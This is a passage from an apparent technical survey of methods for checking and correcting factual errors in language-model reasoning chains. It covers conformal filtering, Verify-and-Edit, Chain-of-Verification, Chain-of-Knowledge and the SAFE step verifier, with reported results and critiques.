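4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
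5. For a new question, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose nine labelled answers have recorded scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.80. For an error rate of 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62. With the entailment scores assumed for the Aristotle chains, R1 would keep its laptop date (0.90) and lose its false death date (0.01), while R3 would keep both dates. For an error rate of 0.05, the position is 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method has to delete everything. At a 5% error rate, the method needs at least 19 labelled answers to keep anything.

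The probability that every claim left in a new answer is true is at least 1 − α. If no two recorded scores are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method isn't much stricter than it needs to be. The lower bound holds because, if the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its highest false-claim score is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The threshold removes all the answer's false claims if that score is among the lowest k, where k is the position from step 4. The chance of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

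The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the labelled questions and the new one could trade places without changing the probabilities. A threshold set on questions about geography may therefore fail on questions about medicine. The labels must also be correct. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the error rate could be 10% overall but much higher for questions about, say, obscure people. It is also an average over possible sets of labelled examples. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 examples into halves, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

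The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but poor scores make the method delete more true claims, because the threshold has to be high enough to catch false claims that scored well. To score a claim, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported the claim. This compares the model with itself, and the researchers used an outside source only when they labelled claims with the help of Google. Scores based on retrieved evidence can replace these counts without changing the procedure.

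In these 2024 tests, the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, and around half of the claims remained. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On competition mathematics, a similar gain required removing only about a tenth of the claims.

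In one of the mathematics examples, GPT-4 was asked to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It got the middle term wrong and answered 3i. Filtering left the correct values of the first and last terms and the expression i + i⁻²⁵ + i. This is more useful than a wrong answer, but the reader still has to finish the calculation.

### Deleting a step together with what depends on it

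Mohri and Hashimoto judge each claim separately. That is reasonable for biographies, where a person's birthplace and profession can stand alone, but in longer arguments it causes the problem seen with Billy Giles. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an algebra example in which judging steps separately removes one that calculates a slope but keeps the next, which begins "Setting these equal".

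They therefore use a stricter standard, coherent factuality, which requires each remaining claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. To apply it, they had GPT-4o draw a dependency graph for each answer, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that build on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims that lead to it along the arrows.

For each threshold, the algorithm keeps the claims whose estimated risk of error is low enough, then removes any claim with an ancestor that was not kept. This produces versions of the answer that range from empty to complete. On labelled examples, the algorithm finds how far it can relax the threshold before a version contains an error or an unsupported inference. It then ranks these limits to choose a threshold for new answers, much as Mohri and Hashimoto do.

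If the graph for the Giles chain had an arrow from each step to the next, deleting the first step, "Billy Giles died in Dublin", would delete the whole chain, leaving no facts about the euro to mislead the model. The first arrow would be there because the model only mentioned Ireland as a result of the first step. It isn't strictly a logical arrow, since Dublin is in Ireland wherever Giles died. Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that GPT-4o often drew these looser arrows, even between false claims, and that they improved the filtered answers. For chains of facts, they may matter more than the logical ones.

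The algorithm can also use the graph to improve the scores. In one version, a claim's risk is the average of its own score and the median score of the claims that build on it, so leading to doubtful conclusions raises a claim's risk. This version kept more claims at the strictest error rates.

A simpler alternative is to filter claims separately and then remove any that depend on a deleted claim. This also gives coherent answers, but it tends to be stricter than the user asked for, because it deletes more claims after the threshold is set. Another alternative is to assume that every step depends on all earlier ones, so that one deletion removes the rest of the chain. This usually kept fewer claims than the graphs did on the mathematics problems, but it did better on a set of word problems, where the reasoning seems to have been more linear.

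Filtering with the graphs kept about 80% of the claims in GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems when 90% of the solutions met the stricter standard, and nearly 90% of the claims when 85% of the solutions met it. However, at a target error rate of 0.1, only 64% of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues then asked the model to complete the filtered solutions, and the results are the best evidence that coherence matters. Without filtering, GPT's error rate was 28%. At a target error rate of 0.05, it fell to 10% when GPT completed solutions filtered with the graph, but only to 26% when the claims had been filtered separately. The difference was smaller at a target of 0.15 (14% against about 19%), perhaps because a looser threshold deletes fewer steps and so leaves fewer gaps in the reasoning.

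These results come from mathematics and word problems and may not carry over to chains of facts. When the researchers tried to draw graphs for biographies, the graphs made no sense and contained loops, because the facts of a person's life aren't derived from one another. Multi-hop questions should suit the method better because each fact leads to the next. The method may have trouble with the traces of reasoning models, which are much longer than these solutions, since GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for answers with many claims.

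### How many claims survive

Strict error targets can remove many true claims, even with a dependency graph. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, report that at error rates below 0.1, the method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues can remove up to 60% of the true claims. They attribute this loss to the scores, which come from a hand-written formula, and train a small model to produce better ones.

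Training makes small adjustments to increase the number of true claims kept, but a rule that either keeps or deletes a claim doesn't show whether a small adjustment helped. Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore let claims count as partly kept during training. They use the original rule when filtering new answers, so the guarantee still applies. Filtering with the trained scores kept up to 141% more claims on competition mathematics and up to 61% more on FELM, which also includes science and world-knowledge questions.

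Filtering against retrieved evidence can be much more destructive. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, let models search Wikipedia up to three times before answering and then filtered the claims in their answers. The results for GPT-4o-mini on 60 HotpotQA questions were as follows:

| Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
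|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53.4% | 79.8% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 27.9% | 51.8% | 83.8% |
| 95% | 5.2% | 10.8% | 78.5% |

An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claim. At the 95% target, 97.2% of the answers met the standard, so the guarantee held, but mostly because about nine in ten answers were empty. More than a fifth of the non-empty answers still contained an unsupported claim. Across two models and three sets of questions, the system kept between 20% and 60% of the claims at the 90% target, and 4% to 31% at the 95% target.

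Part of the reason is the small number of labelled examples. Rehman and Yeh set each threshold with 30 questions, so a 95% target required setting it at the highest of the 30 recorded scores. One false claim with a very high score could therefore delete most of the claims in every other answer. Their scoring method probably contributes too, because it doesn't test whether a passage implies the claim. It multiplies the passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest product. As with function 1, a false date can score almost as well as the true one, so the threshold has to be high enough to remove both.

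A newer model also lost most of its claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna in a setup where the model chose when to search again and what to search for. At the 95% target, it kept 23.6% of its claims on HotpotQA and 10.7% on Natural Questions, where 83% of its answers were left empty. Its remaining answers were more reliable than those of GPT-4o-mini, with 95.2% fully supported on HotpotQA and 89.1% on Natural Questions. In both studies, the model family that wrote the claims also judged whether they had support, so the figures may be too favourable.

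Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that receive reference texts before they answer, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* Small entailment models did as well as or better than language models at scoring claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation in some comparisons. This supports He and colleagues' choice of an entailment model, though filtering deleted many true claims at strict targets with every type of scorer.

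Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when new answers differ from the labelled ones. They set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from a smaller model. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and factuality again dropped below the target. Adding enough such false claims to the labelled examples brought factuality back to the target, but left many more answers empty. If a system's model, search engine or mix of questions changes, it therefore needs new labelled examples, or the stated error rate may no longer hold.

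Because an empty answer passes the usual test, Chen and colleagues propose another measure, sufficient correctness, which requires an answer to contain enough correct information to work out the solution. For the Aristotle question, the answer needs both dates. An answer left with only "Aristotle died in 322 BC" would be fully supported but insufficient unless the reader already knew roughly when laptops appeared. Deletion can't repair such an answer, because removing a false date for the laptop doesn't supply the true one.

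## Fact generation: replacing a step by answering a question about it

If no sampled chain contains the right fact, a method has to take it from the knowledge source. Fact generation does this with a verifying question. He and colleagues use a separate small model for almost every stage, while the Verify-and-Edit method uses one large model for everything except the search.

### From a sentence to a question and back

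He and colleagues start from the same template chain as in fact selection. Their procedure has five stages:

1. For each named entity in a fact (a person, place, date and so on), a model writes a question that has this entity as its answer.
2. A second model answers the question from the original sentence. If it doesn't arrive back at the entity, the method drops the question as badly formed.
3. UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model, answers the remaining questions from the evidence paragraphs.
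4. Another model turns each question and its answer into a statement.
5. Simple rules compare the entailment and contradiction scores of the new statements with those of the sentence that fact selection chose, and decide which to keep.

"Aristotle died in 2000" contains two entities, so it leads to two questions:

| Entity | Question | Likely answer from K1 | New statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | When did Aristotle die? | 322 BC | Aristotle died in 322 BC |
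| Aristotle | Who died in 2000? | Aristotle | Aristotle died in 2000 |

Both questions pass the filter in stage 2 because the sentence answers both. The filter tests only whether a question fits its sentence, so it doesn't detect false sentences. "Who died in 2000?" still contains the false date, and because K1 is about only one person, UnifiedQA may well answer "Aristotle" and recreate the original error. The entailment scores in stage 5 should catch this. With the scores assumed earlier, the sentence with 322 BC gets 0.95 and the sentence with 2000 gets 0.01.

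Stage 5 also prevents a wrong answer from replacing a step that was already correct. For example, K2 supports the statement that the first laptop dates from 1980. If UnifiedQA mistakenly took the year from "Epson HX-20" and answered 20, the new statement would have a low entailment score, and the original would stay.

Because the questions ask about named entities, the method can't replace a step that has none, such as "Laptops need electricity". The test conditions were also favourable because He et al. used the evidence paragraphs that come with StrategyQA, so the method only had to search a few relevant paragraphs for answers, not all of Wikipedia. In this setting, fact generation and fact selection were equally accurate.

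### Verify-and-Edit

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Verify-and-Edit*, also use the verifying question as a search query. Their method runs on a version of GPT-3, and it edits a chain only if the sampled answers disagree:

1. Sample five chains and find the most common answer.
2. If a majority of the chains agree on that answer, keep it and stop.
3. Otherwise, take a chain that gives the most common answer. For each of its sentences, have GPT-3 write a verifying question, based on the sentence and the original question.
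4. Search with the verifying question and keep the most relevant text, usually the three sentences most similar to the question.
5. Have GPT-3 answer the verifying question from this text in a full sentence, and replace the old sentence with the new one.
6. Give GPT-3 the original question and the edited chain, and have it answer again.

The agreement score in step 2 takes into account the probability the model assigned to each chain, so it differs slightly from a majority vote.

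Zhao and colleagues use an example to explain why they search with a question. The original question asks for the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the model's chain wrongly names John Kennedy as that president. Searching with this false sentence tends to return pages about Kennedy because it contains his name. The question "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?" leaves the name out, so the search uses only the office and the date, which identify Barack Obama.

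Some questions would expose the false claim without helping to answer the original question. For example, searching for "When is John Kennedy's birthday?" would show that Kennedy was born in 1917, but not which president was born in 1961. GPT-3's input therefore includes the original question when it generates the verifying question, so that the verifying question can target the information needed for the answer.

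Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found little benefit from planning questions over searching with the claim itself. They used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, to check 293 claims from FEVER, its harder sequel FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. One version of their system searched once with the claim. Another had the model write up to three verifying questions, search with each, and follow up on any that remained open.

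When the system searched all of Wikipedia, the single search found complete evidence for 109 of the 128 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims that had any, and asking questions found it for 112. Over all 293 claims, asking questions corrected 18 verdicts and made 16 wrong. That difference is too small to mean much, since repeating the single search unchanged altered 32 verdicts. Asking questions also required more than four times as many calls to the model.

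The result doesn't refute the Kennedy argument. In Kennedy's case, the false part of the sentence is the name that the search depends on. Many false claims get only a detail wrong, as "Aristotle died in 2000" does, and a search for that sentence will still find pages about Aristotle. Pavlíček and colleagues also ranked every passage, including those found with the questions, by its relevance to the original claim, so a passage about Obama might have ranked below one about Kennedy. Verifying questions probably help most when a step names the wrong person or thing.

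### Rewriting every sentence

When the samples disagree, Verify-and-Edit rewrites every sentence of the chain, without first deciding whether each step is supported, contradicted or unknown. In one example, the question is how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and her Merry Men* has written. GPT-3's chain correctly identified the writer as Tony Robinson but credited him with seven books. Verify-and-Edit replaced both sentences. The new sentence about Robinson had the same content as the old one, and the new sentence about the books gave the correct number, 16.

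Rewriting a true sentence has no benefit and may introduce an error. If each rewrite had a 5% chance of doing so, a chain with four true sentences would have a 19% chance of ending up with at least one error (1 − 0.95⁴). He et al. reduce this risk by comparing the new statement with the old one, which Verify-and-Edit does not do.

Writing only one question per sentence can also lose information. Given "Aristotle, who taught Alexander the Great, died in 2000", the method might generate the question "When did Aristotle die?" and replace the whole sentence with "Aristotle died in 322 BC." This would correct the date but remove the mention of Alexander. If the original question was about Alexander's teacher, the chain would lose the fact that connected it to that question.

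### What Verify-and-Edit achieved

Zhao and colleagues compared the method with self-consistency on three datasets, using several sources of evidence. DrQA is an older question-answering system, and they used only its search component. The figures, from 2023, are percentages of correct answers:

| Dataset | Self-consistency | Edited with Wikipedia | Edited with DrQA | Edited with Google | Edited with the dataset's own paragraphs |
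|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial HotpotQA | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.0 | 37.7 | 56.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.7 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| FEVER | 52.0 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 53.9 | – |

Two of these test sets were deliberately hard. Adversarial HotpotQA adds misleading paragraphs to the evidence for a selection of questions, about half of which an earlier version of GPT-3 had answered wrongly. For FEVER, Zhao and colleagues chose 1,000 claims so that GPT-3, using a single chain of thought, got exactly half right. The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, where there are fewer errors to correct.

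The HotpotQA gain also comes from few questions. Zhao and colleagues describe a set of 250, but their percentages fit a total of 308. If the total is 308, editing with Google raised the number of correct answers from 96 to 116, and the results with Wikipedia and DrQA differ by one question. On FEVER, editing with Google produced 19 more correct verdicts out of 1,000. Zhao and colleagues had expected a small gain there because checking a FEVER claim takes fewer reasoning steps.

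On HotpotQA, using the dataset's own paragraphs as evidence instead of Google results raised accuracy by 19 points, to 56.8%. These paragraphs always included the ones needed for the answer, cut down to their relevant sentences, so Zhao and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound for a nearly perfect search. The same change added only 3.6 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, so most of the remaining errors there must have had a cause other than the search.

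None of the comparisons gave GPT-3 the retrieved text without the editing, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from asking about each step and how much from having relevant passages. This matters a good deal for the 56.8% result, since a model that read the same trimmed paragraphs before answering might have done well without any verifying questions.

Zhao and colleagues also describe their improvement on HotpotQA as 3.8 times that of ReAct, a 2022 method in which the model alternates between reasoning and looking things up in Wikipedia. Verify-and-Edit gained 6.5 points over self-consistency, and ReAct gained 1.7. But the ReAct result comes from its own paper, which used Google's PaLM on the full dataset, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3 on the hard selection. The accuracies were close, at 37.7% for Verify-and-Edit and 35.1% for ReAct.

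The sources of evidence also differed. When Verify-and-Edit used Wikipedia, as ReAct did, it gained 4.5 points, 2.6 times as much as ReAct. On FEVER, however, ReAct gained 4.2 points and Verify-and-Edit gained only 1.9. Only a test with the same model and questions could show which method is better.

In a small human study, two volunteers compared edited and unedited chains for 50 HotpotQA questions and judged which was more factually consistent. They preferred the edited chain 53% of the time and the unedited one 17% of the time, with ties in 30%. This supports the claim that editing improves source faithfulness, though the volunteers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. If each volunteer gave the three verdicts in the overall proportions, they agreed on about 55% of the questions, compared with 40% expected by chance.

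There are surprisingly few ties. Zhao and colleagues report that their method edits about 40% of answers, so most questions in a random sample should be ties. Either the 50 questions came mainly from the edited cases, or the method edited far more often on this set. In the first case, the 53% describes the effect of editing on uncertain chains, not on the model's output as a whole.

### Deciding which answers to edit

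Editing only uncertain answers saves money and protects correct ones. Zhao and colleagues varied the agreement threshold below which the method edits a chain. On adversarial HotpotQA, accuracy rose with the threshold until about three of five, then fell. Above that point, most of the additional edits affected answers that were already right, and the retrieved text sometimes disrupted sound reasoning.

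The reason is partly arithmetic. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates the changes that a revision makes into helpful ones, from wrong to right, and harmful ones, from right to wrong. Let a be the share of answers that were right before editing, r the share of wrong answers that editing repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

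(1 − a) · r − a · h

Suppose editing repairs a fraction r = 25% of wrong answers and spoils a fraction h = 3% of right ones. If half of the answers were right at the start, accuracy rises by 11 points. If 90% were right, it falls by 0.2 points, even though the rates are the same. Editing breaks even when the starting accuracy is r/(r + h), or about 89%. The study looked at models revising their answers without search, but the same calculation applies to edits based on evidence. As models get more questions right, editing everything makes less sense and choosing which answers to edit matters more.

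Agreement between sampled answers is an imperfect way to choose what to edit, because a model can make the same mistake in most of its samples. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 was asked whether the directors of two films, *Up and Down* (1965) and *Anna* (1951), came from the same country. Four of five chains ended in the wrong answer, "no", but they named three different directors for *Up and Down*, so at least some of them had to contain a false fact. A rule based only on agreement between the answers would leave these chains unedited.

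Xu and colleagues therefore compare the reasoning as well. For each pair of chains, an entailment model compares every sentence of one chain with the sentences of the other. A sentence's score is the highest value of entailment minus contradiction that it reaches, and the lowest sentence score becomes the score of the pair. One claim that conflicts with the other chain is therefore enough to give the pair a low score. If k of n chains agree on the answer and s is the average score over all pairs, taken in both directions, the combined score is

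½ · [2(k − n/2)/n + s]

The method edits the chain if this score is below zero. For the two films, k is 4 and n is 5, so the answers contribute 0.6. The combined score was −0.13, which puts s at about −0.86, and the conflicts in the reasoning outweighed the agreement on the answer.

This rule caught 58% of GPT-4's wrong answers on HotpotQA, compared with 49% for agreement alone, and 65% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 37%. When Xu and colleagues used it to decide which chains Verify-and-Edit should change, accuracy rose by a further 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 2.8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA.

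The improvement on 2WikiMultihopQA required many more edits. The precision and recall that Xu and colleagues report imply that the new rule flagged 509 of the 1,000 questions, while agreement alone flagged 288. In both cases, about half of the flagged answers were already right. Some of these false alarms came from mistakes by the entailment model, and others from chains that reached the same correct answer by different routes or included different details. Xu and colleagues edited with the datasets' own paragraphs, which made unnecessary edits less likely to do damage. With an ordinary search engine, h would probably be higher, and the extra edits might do more harm than good.

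A newer way of measuring agreement doesn't remove the problem either. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a system that uses three sampled answers to decide whether a question needs further work. When the model could draw on its memory, agreement reached about 0.976 out of 1 on some HotpotQA questions that the system should have sent for further work. Restricting the model to the retrieved passages made the score more useful, but all three answers could then be that the passages didn't contain the information needed. They would agree almost perfectly even though the question needed another search.

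### How verifying questions fail

Even when a chain needs editing, a verifying question can repeat the error it is meant to correct. In its step about Lil Jon, GPT-3 wrote that his top-ranked song was "Get Low", with the East Side Boyz. A model might ask, "With whom did Lil Jon record his top-ranked song, 'Get Low'?" The passage would name the East Side Boyz, and the new sentence would repeat the false claim about the ranking. "What was Lil Jon's top-ranked song?" avoids this because it leaves out the false claim. He and colleagues' procedure will often produce both kinds of question, since each question asks about one entity and keeps the rest of the sentence.

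Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, measured how much the form of the question affects accuracy. They had the open-weight model Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer them from memory and revise the draft. On 55 requests for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, 22% of the items in the final lists were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions that contained the claim. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true.

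Hiding the draft from the model also helped. When the model wrote and answered the open questions with the draft in view, 15% of the items were right, compared with 22% when it answered each question separately. Verify-and-Edit also hides the old sentence from the model that answers a verifying question. That model sees the question and the retrieved text, but the question itself can still reveal the old claim.

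Newer models remain sensitive to a wrong suggestion even when they have the right evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence and added a confident wrong answer to the prompt. One model, Nemotron, lost 102 correct answers and gained 18, a net loss of 16.1 percentage points. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, adopted it for 19 of 468 questions that it had otherwise answered correctly and declined to answer 34 others. A whole wrong answer is a stronger hint than a false detail inside a question, so a bad verifying question may do less harm.

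One could screen the questions for false assumptions, but *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checks of this kind make a model worse at answering questions in general.

A sound question can still lead to the wrong passage, and a passage on the right subject may be more dangerous than an obviously irrelevant one. Pavlíček and colleagues tested the same claims against small collections of hand-picked evidence and against all of Wikipedia. On the 128 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims with evidence, the single search led to 101 correct verdicts with either source. On the 65 claims labelled "not enough information", correct verdicts fell from 49 with the hand-picked evidence to 14 with Wikipedia.

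For most of those 65 claims, the small collections had nothing on the subject, so the model correctly declined to decide. Wikipedia did have pages on the subject, and with those the model usually called the claim supported or refuted. Some of these verdicts may have been right, since FEVER's annotators missed some of the relevant evidence. But a model that treats a related page as proof will probably also draw an answer from a page that doesn't contain one, and fact generation would then replace a step of unknown truth with a newly invented one.

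The prompts of Verify-and-Edit do little to prevent this on multi-hop questions. They give GPT-3 a few examples of how to answer verifying questions, and every example for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA ends with an answer. Only the FEVER prompt includes an example in which the text lacks the information and the model should say so.

Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes a more cautious procedure for engineering documents. If the system has low confidence in its answer to a verifying question, it retrieves more documents and tries again, then flags any claim it still can't verify for a person to review. This deals sensibly with unknown steps, but the evidence that it works is weak. The three factuality scores in Joseph's comparison (55.9, 60.8 and 71.4) are identical to scores that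 Dhuliawala and colleagues reported earlier for different systems writing biographies.

Answering from memory is an unreliable substitute for a better search. It can help when the model knows the fact but got it wrong in a longer text. On another set of list questions, only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were right, but Llama correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names. If the model never learned the fact, a narrower question can't help. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applied the method of Dhuliawala and colleagues to questions about chemicals and materials. The error rate fell only from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecules and rose slightly, from 5.8% to 6.0%, for crystals.

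A model can also misread the right passage. It could misread K1 as saying that Aristotle died in 384 BC, the year he was born. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorized the mistakes of a verifier with one billion parameters. The verifier sometimes treated words shared by the claim and the text as support, failed to combine information from several sentences, or misread negations and dates. It also rejected claims because a minor part lacked explicit evidence, and sometimes invented justifications that weren't in the text.

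When the evidence is easy to find, most errors are misreadings or related mistakes. With the small collections, Pavlíček and colleagues counted 62 wrong results on claims that had evidence. In 56 of them the model had been given all of the annotated evidence, so a better search would have corrected very few. Some of these 56 errors came from rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts, which changed the model's verdict to "not enough information" in 18 cases, often wrongly. In others the model was too strict. For instance, it didn't accept that a passage calling a film science fiction refuted the claim that it was a horror film. The model was judging claims rather than answering verifying questions, but both tasks require the same reading.

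A false replacement doesn't always make the final answer wrong. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) inserted false facts into the traces of a reasoning model that had answered correctly. In one example, the model accepted the false fact and reasoned from it all the way to the answer. In another, it accepted the fact but dropped it a few steps later. In a third, it rejected the fact at once and still answered correctly. These examples don't show how often each outcome occurs.

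Finally, a replacement can be true but irrelevant to the question. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a question about which show, other than *Hello Ross*, the comedian Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016. GPT-3 first named *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*, which was wrong, and then described it as a talk show hosted by Fallon. Verify-and-Edit corrected the first sentence to *Chelsea Does*. For the second, it generated a question about which talk show Jimmy Fallon hosts, and the answer was again *The Tonight Show*. The leftover sentence about Fallon did not stop GPT-3 from answering correctly.

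Zhao and colleagues note that such chains, in which one mistake leads to another, are common in the dataset. Verify-and-Edit generates each question from the original sentence, so a question about a later step still relies on the earlier mistake after the method has corrected it. In the chain about Billy Giles, the method could replace Dublin with Belfast in the first step, yet the next question could still be which country Dublin is in. Asking about a step only after correcting the ones before it would avoid this.

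## Checking steps while the chain is being written

Later steps in a chain often depend on earlier ones, so correcting a finished chain one sentence at a time can fix a mistake but leave its consequences in place. *Chain-of-Knowledge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question asking for the birth year of the Argentine actor who directed *El Tio Disparate*. The model's first sentence wrongly names Fernando Birri as the director, and its second is about when Birri was born.

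Verify-and-Edit writes both verifying questions from the original chain, so it may correct the director to Palito Ortega but will still search for Birri's birth date. The search can return the correct date for Birri, so the edited chain could consist of two true statements about two different men. Its source faithfulness would be perfect even though its only birth date would be the wrong man's.

### Correcting each step before writing the next

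Li and colleagues avoid this by correcting the first sentence before the model writes the second. Like Verify-and-Edit, their method samples five chains and edits only if the answers disagree. It then repeats three operations until it reaches an answer:

1. Write a query about the current sentence and run it on a suitable knowledge source.
2. Have the model rewrite the sentence in light of the result.
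3. Give the model the question and the corrected sentences so far, and have it write the next sentence.

In the example, the search corrects the director to Ortega, so the next sentence is about Ortega's birth, and the next query is too.

The method also chooses its sources by subject, using Wikipedia, Wikidata and tables for general facts and specialised sources for medicine, physics and biology. It queries Wikidata and tables in a formal language. To check that the footballer Leroy Sané is Souleymane Sané's son, for example, it searches Wikidata for Souleymane Sané's child. Like a good verifying question, the query leaves out the claim being checked.

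With three worked examples in the prompt, a 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 34.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly using the method and 31.8% using Verify-and-Edit. With six examples, the scores were 35.4% and 34.4%. The gain was larger on medical exam questions (73.3% against 67.1% with six examples), where specialised sources probably helped. The two methods also use different sources, so these scores don't show how much the order of correction contributed.

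Two other systems from 2023 correct a chain as it develops. In KD-CoT, the model breaks the question into smaller ones, and a separate question-answering system answers each from retrieved text before the model continues. In Search-in-the-Chain, the model first drafts a whole series of queries with its own answers. If a search strongly contradicts one of the answers, the model receives the correction and redrafts the rest of the series.

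Working in order means that the searches for different steps can't run at the same time, and that a bad correction affects every later step. If the search had replaced Birri with another wrong director, the model would have gone on to write about that person. Working in order also helps little when the steps don't depend on each other. In the Aristotle example, an error about Aristotle's death doesn't change the date of the first laptop.

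### SAFE: a separate verifier for each step

Kwon and colleagues developed a stricter version of this approach, SAFE, in which one model, the generator, writes the chain and another, the verifier, checks it. The generator may add only one fact or inference at a time, small enough to express as a single triple. The verifier receives the question, the passages and all the steps so far. It returns an error type (or none), a diagnosis and guidance on what to write next. If it finds an error, the generator revises the step before continuing, with at most three retries. A chain may have up to ten steps.

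The verifier looks for four types of error:

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | The step repeats earlier work, wanders off the subject or adds nothing | Stating a second time that a director was German |
| Attribution | The passages don't support the step, or it skips a necessary link | Placing Lake Eden in New York when the passage puts it in Alberta |
| Logical | An inference doesn't follow from the earlier steps | Getting a comparison of two dates the wrong way round |
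| Final answer | The conclusion doesn't answer the question | Naming a director when the question asks for a film |

A step can be true and supported and still fail this check. In one example, the question was which of two films, *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or *Her Honor, the Governor*, had the director who died earlier. The generator began by correctly stating when Chester Withey died. But it hadn't yet established that Withey directed *Her Honor, the Governor*, so the verifier rejected the step and had the generator state that link first. When the generator checked its own work instead, it accepted the step and answered "Chester Withey" rather than naming a film.

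Kwon and colleagues trained the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 11,500 examples built from the training questions of three multi-hop datasets. They started with correct chains and had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, insert errors of known types. They then added cases similar to the mistakes an early version of the verifier made in use, which raised the final accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Adding 5,300 examples with incomplete or inconsistent evidence lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, probably because they taught the verifier to approve unsupported steps.

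The main test used five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each dataset. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Dataset | No verification | Generator checks itself | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 80.8 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| HotpotQA | 85.5 | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| MuSiQue | 63.9 | 63.3 | 75.6 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

The gain is largest on MuSiQue, where chains are longer, so an early error can affect more steps. Of the errors the verifier found, 59% were in the first three steps.

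When the generator checked its own steps, the results were worse than with no checking, and one example suggests why. The question was about the 1900 population of Arizona's second largest city. According to the passages, that city was Tucson, with a population of 7,531. The generator mistook Phoenix for the second largest city, and its check accepted the error. When it didn't find Phoenix's population in the passages, it generated an instruction to use outside sources and then gave the figure 10,611.

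The exact average for self-checking is doubtful. For one generator, Llama-3.1-8B, the main results give 74.3%, but two further tests give about 56%. One used a smaller sample and the other used a different model to grade the answers, but neither change affected the other generators nearly as much. If 56% is right, the average for self-checking is about 72%, which would strengthen the case against it. SAFE's advantage doesn't depend on which figure is right. When Llama-3.3-70B graded all the answers, SAFE averaged 85.0%, compared with 73.2% without verification.

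### Is the verifier only checking?

The five generators scored between 66.6% and 80.7% on their own and between 84% and 87% with SAFE. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the method works with any generator. It may also mean that the verifier does much of the reasoning. The verifier's guidance for the Lake Eden step gave the correct province and the passage to cite, so the generator only had to copy them.

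An experiment with shorter feedback supports this reading. Gemma-3-12B scored 77.8% without verification and 81.9% when it received only the diagnosis of each error. When it received only the guidance on what to write, it scored 85.5%, about twice the improvement. Kwon and colleagues don't compare SAFE with a model of the same size trained to answer the same questions directly. That comparison would show how much of the gain comes from checking.

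Most of the errors found (64.1%) were also procedural, such as repetition and irrelevant steps, rather than false facts. SAFE's results are therefore good evidence for supervising a chain as a model writes it, but weaker evidence for checking facts against a source.

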